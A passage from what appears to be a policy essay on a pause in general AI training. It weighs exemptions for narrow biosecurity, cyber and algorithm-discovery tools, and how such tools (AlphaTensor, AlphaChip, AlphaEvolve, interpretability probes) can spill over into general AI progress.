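Another defence is to detect outbreaks early. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project of the non-profit SecureBio, reads the genetic material in wastewater and looks for signs of new pathogens, including ones that doctors are not testing for. It also contributed data to METAGENE-1 (2025), a seven-billion-weight model trained on more than 1.5 trillion letters of genetic sequence, mostly from wastewater. The model learns what sequences are normal in sewage, so that unusual ones stand out. By the rule of thumb above, its training fell in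 the middle band of MIRI's draft, where inspectors can approve a run.

The main limit here is probably the amount of sequencing. If one fragment in a billion comes from a new virus, a laboratory that reads a billion fragments will see about one, which is too few to prove anything. If it reads 100 billion, it will see about 100. If infections and the virus's share of the fragments both double every three days, reading 100 times as many fragments would detect the outbreak about 20 days earlier, because a hundredfold increase takes between six and seven doublings. Reading more fragments depends on money, sampling sites and laboratory capacity. Better models can interpret a faint signal sooner, but they cannot find a virus that is missing from the sample.

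### Progress in each field during a hold

In cyber defence, most progress during a hold would come from using existing models better. The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge improved greatly in a year, partly through better software around the models. Current general models are far stronger than the ones those teams used, and defenders could also pay for longer searches. Experience with curl suggests that AI may eventually find few new flaws in well-audited software, but most software has been audited much less. Replacing the most exposed programs with formally verified ones would eliminate some kinds of flaw. In the meantime, the slowest step would be getting people to review patches and install them.

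An exemption for training specialised cyber models is therefore hard to justify. A good cyber model would probably start from a general model that already programs well, the added training might raise that general skill, and attackers could use the result. Without such models, defenders would lose some accuracy, but attackers who depend on models from companies that obey the hold would be stuck at the same level. Exempting the software around existing models, such as tools that test and distribute patches, would be safer. The balance would change if a country outside the hold kept training stronger models, because defenders would then face attacks that their own tools could not match. Defence may also stay behind where attacks take far fewer resources than repairs.

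In biosecurity, protein and genome models could improve at nearly their present speed without raising general capability, provided that the hold's rules defined narrow models by their training data. Screening and wastewater monitoring would hardly slow down. Researchers would lose any help from better language models with reading papers and planning experiments. That loss would matter most for new vaccines and treatments, although those also need laboratory work and clinical trials that AI can't do alone. Inspectors could approve a model trained on sewage sequences fairly easily. Approving a successor to Evo 2 would be harder, because they would have to decide whether it could train on the viruses that Arc Institute left out, and whether anyone could download its weights.

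## How narrow tools can speed up general AI research

A narrow model can speed up general AI research even if its own skills don't transfer to other tasks. This spillover can come through algorithms and chips, training signals that other developers reuse, insight into how networks work, or people and money. For example, while a model trained only on DNA is of little use to a company that builds chatbots, a model that can only find faster ways to multiply matrices is very useful to it, because training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices.

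### Better algorithms and chips

Google DeepMind has produced the best-known examples. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog et al., 2022) describes AlphaTensor, which looks for ways to multiply matrices using fewer multiplications of individual numbers. The usual method needs eight multiplications for two 2×2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs seven, and applying it twice handles two 4×4 matrices in 49 instead of 64.

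AlphaTensor learned to play a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional table of numbers that represents the matrix multiplication problem. Each move subtracts a simple pattern from the table and loses the player one point, and the game ends when only zeros are left. Every move corresponds to one multiplication, so a shorter game gives an algorithm with fewer multiplications. AlphaTensor finished the game for 4×4 matrices in 47 moves. Its method, applied repeatedly to 1,024×1,024 matrices, would use about 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

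That record holds only in an arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1, which neural networks do not normally use. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor improved on the best known methods for some other matrix sizes, in one case cutting 80 multiplications to 76. Fawzi and colleagues also rewarded it for speed on particular hardware, where its algorithms ran faster than human designs. AlphaTensor trained on its own games and made-up examples, without any text, so a rule that defined narrowness by training data would exempt it.

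Its successor AlphaDev builds short programs out of a processor's basic instructions. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) rewarded it for programs that sorted numbers correctly and quickly. One of its programs sorts five numbers in 42 instructions, where the best human program took 46, and its routines are now part of a standard library for the programming language C++. AI developers can use these routines like anyone else, but the benefit to AI is probably slight because sorting is a small part of AI training.

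Chip design is a more direct route. AlphaChip decides where to put the large blocks of a chip, such as its memory. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of its AI chip, the TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after, and that AlphaChip beat human experts by a wider margin each time.

Other chip designers dispute that AlphaChip beats older methods. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, compared it with human experts and with simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and gradually stops accepting those that make it worse. Goldie and colleagues objected to an earlier version of the comparison. They said the critics had not first trained AlphaChip on other chips, had used a twentieth of the machines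 that gather its experience, had stopped training too soon and had tested outdated designs. Cheng and colleagues have since used Google's pretrained version, almost ten times as many of those machines, twice the suggested amount of training and modern designs. The human experts and simulated annealing still did better, with far fewer resources.

*Nature* investigated the original paper, which it had published, and upheld it in 2024 with an addendum. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*, a leading critic, Igor Markov, works for Synopsys, a competitor. But Cheng and colleagues say that, as of November 2025, Google had not released all the data and code needed to reproduce the result. Google's repeated use of the layouts is good evidence that they work, but weaker evidence that they are better than what the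 engineers would otherwise have used, and only that difference counts as spillover. If the critics are right, an exemption for AlphaChip would have added little to general AI.

AlphaEvolve has the best-documented effect on AI training, but it is a general system put to narrow use. Google's Gemini models propose programs, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve's reliance on a pretrained language model with AlphaTensor's specialised network. AlphaEvolve also did well on AlphaTensor's own problem, matrix multiplication. It multiplied 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 scalar multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in that setting.

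Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing worldwide. The system also sped up one important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. The calculation must therefore have taken about 5% of the training time, so speeding it up further could never save more than that. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) adds that Google now regularly uses the system in designing its next TPUs. These are the company's own figures.

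A hold that let people keep running existing general models would not stop AlphaEvolve, even if it made no exception for training narrow systems. It would delay stronger versions, since Google DeepMind expects AlphaEvolve to improve as its underlying language models do.

### What a 1% saving is worth

Suppose a tool cuts the computing needed to train a model by 1%, roughly what AlphaEvolve did for Gemini. A developer with the same chips then has 1/0.99 times as much effective compute. If algorithms otherwise multiply effective compute by *g* each year, the tool is worth

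days of progress = 365 × ln(1/0.99) ÷ ln *g*

When *g* is 3, the estimate Scher and colleagues use, this comes to 3.3 days. Every later model arrives 3.3 days earlier than it would have, but the gap does not keep growing. A company would have to find a new 1% saving every month to gain 40 days a year, which would make its progress about 11% faster.

A hold that slows other algorithmic research changes the answer:

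| Progress from all other algorithms | Days of progress from one 1% saving |
|---|---|
| 6 times a year | 2.0 |
| 3 times a year | 3.3 |
| 20% a year | 20 |
| 5% a year | 75 |
| None | No finite number |

The last row has no answer because, with everything else stopped, no amount of waiting would produce the same gain. The saving is equally small in every row, but under a complete hold it would be the only progress, and a regulator who had promised to keep general capability constant would have missed that target by 1%.

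That failure may not matter much. A new 1% saving in compute every month for five years would multiply effective compute by about 1.8, while unrestricted progress that tripled it every year would multiply it by 243. A regulator who knew about the savings could offset them by lowering a training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 5.5 × 10²³ over the same period.

A single large discovery would be more serious. Google DeepMind says that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers, the kind of network behind language models. The same gain on a frontier model would equal about 230 days of progress at the threefold rate. A gain that large is unlikely there, because frontier developers have already spent years removing such inefficiencies, but nobody can rule it out. An exemption for algorithm-finding tools would therefore usually advance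 general AI by days and might occasionally advance it by months.

### Training signals that other developers can reuse

A narrow project can also make general models easier to train. Reinforcement learning needs a supply of tasks and an efficient way to score attempts at them. A theorem-proving team has to build a collection of formal statements and a system that turns Lean's check of each attempted proof into a reward. Another developer could use both to train a general model. The AI Cyber Challenge's automatic scores for crashes and patches could also serve as rewards.

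Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, say that reinforcement learning has been critical to the success of language models, particularly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers consistently and with little computation. Proof checkers allow such checking on problems that have no final number to check. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 are general models that their developers trained with rewards from the proof checker Lean, and Zouak and colleagues did something similar on a small scale with counterexamples.

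Those projects set out to make better provers. There is less evidence that a leading company has used proof checkers or security tasks to improve its main general model, partly because companies seldom publish what they train on. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview points the other way, since the company says it did not explicitly train the model's security skills. The mechanism is well established, but it is unknown how much narrow projects have contributed through it.

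Making a checker more trustworthy also makes it a better source of rewards. For example, EasyProver's precautions against cheating would also stop a model from being rewarded in training for proving the wrong theorem.

### Understanding put to use

Interpretability research can give engineers ideas for better models. The most discussed case is induction heads, which Anthropic researchers described in 2022. An induction head looks for an earlier appearance of the current token and predicts that the token that came next then will come next again. Once "Maria Lopez" has appeared in a story, an induction head helps the model predict "Lopez" after the next "Maria".

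*Interpretability externalities case study*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the developers of a network design called H3 and of its successor, Hyena, credited interpretability research as an inspiration. Ordinary language models compare each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the work. In H3, the corresponding work only slightly more than doubles.

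One commenter replied that, as far as they knew, no advance of this kind had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. Another answered that interpretability had produced equally few methods for alignment, and that more people were trying to use it for capability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, however, says that sustained study of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to each other, has led to "numerous fundamental improvements", although much of that study was less formal than interpretability researchers' usual work.

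Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, found that most capability advances had come from broad insights and trial and error, and very few from interpretability. But they warned that this might only be because interpretability lagged behind the models. Better tools would probably help both safety and capability. They recommended showing work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely.

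The researchers consulted disagreed about how closely interpretability's use in alignment is tied to its use in advancing capabilities. Lucius thought proper alignment would require understanding a language model well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, and he expected that much insight to carry a high risk of massive capability gains. In his view, interpretability is harmless only while it is too weak to be useful. Stephen Casper answered that many techniques for making networks easier to understand also make them perform worse, so publishing those should be fairly safe.

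Neel Nanda worried more about secrecy. He wanted a large, thriving field and thought that trying to trace every indirect effect on capability would paralyse it. Nate Soares's ideal was a large community whose members shared findings freely with each other but not with outsiders, and did not use them to advance capabilities. A commenter quoted someone who also argued against secrecy, saying that tools improve because thousands of people use and repair them. That person would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if it meant everyone could look inside their models fairly easily.

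Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire have since used such tools directly in training, to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models present as fact. Checking a claim usually takes a person or another model with a search engine, which is too expensive for reinforcement learning. They instead trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether a claim was true and whether a correction had worked. They then used the probes' scores as rewards to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion weights.

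The finished system produced 58% fewer hallucinations, but *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary, shows that the training accounts for only part of this. The model's changed behaviour contributed 10 percentage points. Inserting corrections into the text contributed 35 by keeping the model from building on its earlier mistakes, and repairing individual claims contributed the rest. Scores on standard benchmarks did not fall, but Goodfire does not report that they rose, so the result is not evidence of greater general capability.

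Using probes to check claims during training could matter more than the result itself. The training run cost about $2,500 for some 360 steps, and the same money would have paid for only three to five steps with another model judging every claim. Mathematics and programming improved quickly under reinforcement learning because checking answers was cheap. If probes can make checking cheap for medical advice or legal writing too, interpretability could help developers train general models on much more of what people do. The evidence so far comes from one model and one kind of task.

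### People, money and attention

A narrow project can speed up general AI without anyone reusing its results. Goldie and Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, went on to found Ricursive Intelligence. The Star's *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI* (2026) reports their argument that AI could design better chips, which would produce better AI, which could then design still better chips. By January 2026 the company had raised $335 million at a $4 billion valuation with fewer than ten employees, according to Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*. The founders' reputation came largely from AlphaChip, whose advantage over older methods is still disputed, so a narrow tool can attract money to AI whether or not it works as well as its developers claim.

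Alignment work can also slow general AI research by drawing researchers away from it. An academic who commented on Hobbhahn and Chan's essay had colleagues who published many papers on ordinary machine learning. He thought it would be an improvement if he persuaded them to work on interpretability, even though they might still choose topics useful for capability.

Forethought weighs these effects in deciding which protective tools to accelerate. Tools such as automated negotiators are peripheral to AI research. They can speed up the arrival of powerful AI only by adding to hype and investment, and they delay it by drawing talented people out of other AI work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small, so the choice should depend on the tools' direct benefits.

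Tools that automate research are different, because progress in automating one field may help to automate others. Forethought would compare the expected benefit of having the tool earlier with the expected benefit of the extra time the world would have without it. It does not estimate either, but the earlier arithmetic gives a sense of scale. Suppose a verification tool would secure important software a year sooner and bring powerful AI forward by 3.3 days. Building it is a mistake only if 3.3 more days of preparation are worth more than a year of better security. If the tool doubled the speed of frontier training, it would bring powerful AI forward by 230 days, and someone who thought the world badly unprepared might reasonably decide not to build it. Forethought adds that the disadvantage of going without such tools will grow as AI applications account for more of what matters in the world.

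During a hold, the spillover would add to the stock of unused improvements and so make the restart more abrupt. It would not necessarily bring powerful AI forward, because the hold would set the date. Protective projects normally compete with general AI laboratories for engineers, but once a hold began, engineers and investors who could no longer work on or fund general models would probably move into whatever the rules exempted. Companies might keep whole teams together there until the hold ended. That would help the exempted work, but it would also keep the industry ready to resume general AI development.

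### Secrecy, licensing and bans on reuse

Secrecy can keep a discovery from competitors, but it doesn't stop a discoverer that also trains general models from using the discovery itself. Google, which built AlphaEvolve, applied its savings directly to training Gemini. Secrecy would work better for an independent theorem-proving team, which could release its proofs and keep its training tasks at the inspected site. But outsiders would find it harder to build a better prover, and the team's claims about its methods would be harder to test, as in the AlphaChip dispute.

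Secrecy would harm interpretability more, for the reasons Nanda gave. A hold also weakens the case for secrecy, because laboratories that may not train stronger models cannot immediately use a published insight to improve one, while safety researchers everywhere can use it at once. Publishing would then add to the danger mainly when training of stronger models restarts, and regulators could allow for that by setting the first new cap lower. This only works if inspectors can see what goes into training runs. Otherwise a secret project could use the published work too, and the trusted circle that Hobbhahn and Chan proposed would be a sensible compromise for the riskiest findings.

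Licensing could restrict who uses a tool and for what purpose. Governments already have some of the means to do this, since the AlphaChip team checked that it was complying with export controls before releasing its code. But it is late to license AlphaEvolve, which became generally available in July 2026, according to an update to the announcement of its trial for Google Cloud customers (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). Its basic loop of proposing, testing and improving programs is also public, and a programmer with a strong general model could build a version of it. Google could still refuse to let customers use its own version to make AI training cheaper.

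A ban on reuse would forbid general AI developers from applying what narrow tools discover. Inspectors under a treaty like MIRI's, which would already restrict algorithm research, could look for newly discovered methods in the training code. Policing a better scheduling rule in a data centre would be much harder, and policing AlphaDev's sorting routines would be pointless because they come with a standard library.

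How much a ban would hinder safety research depends on its wording. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how Google researchers used AlphaEvolve to generate and test about 2,500 designs for probes that monitor Gemini. A ban on using AI tools to improve other AI systems could have forbidden this work, but a narrower ban on using the tools' discoveries to train more capable general models would have allowed it, because the probes only read the activations of a finished model. The narrower ban would still forbid Goodfire's method, which uses probes in training, even though its purpose was to make a model more truthful.

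These rules do little about people and money, which can move into general AI research without anyone reusing an algorithm. Casper suggested to Hobbhahn and Chan that researchers doing risky work should have no stake in the potential profits. A regulator could make that a condition of an exemption, which would discourage people from using a protective project as the first step towards a company like Ricursive. But it would also shut out firms like Goodfire, which sells software for designing models and carried out the research on probes as rewards.
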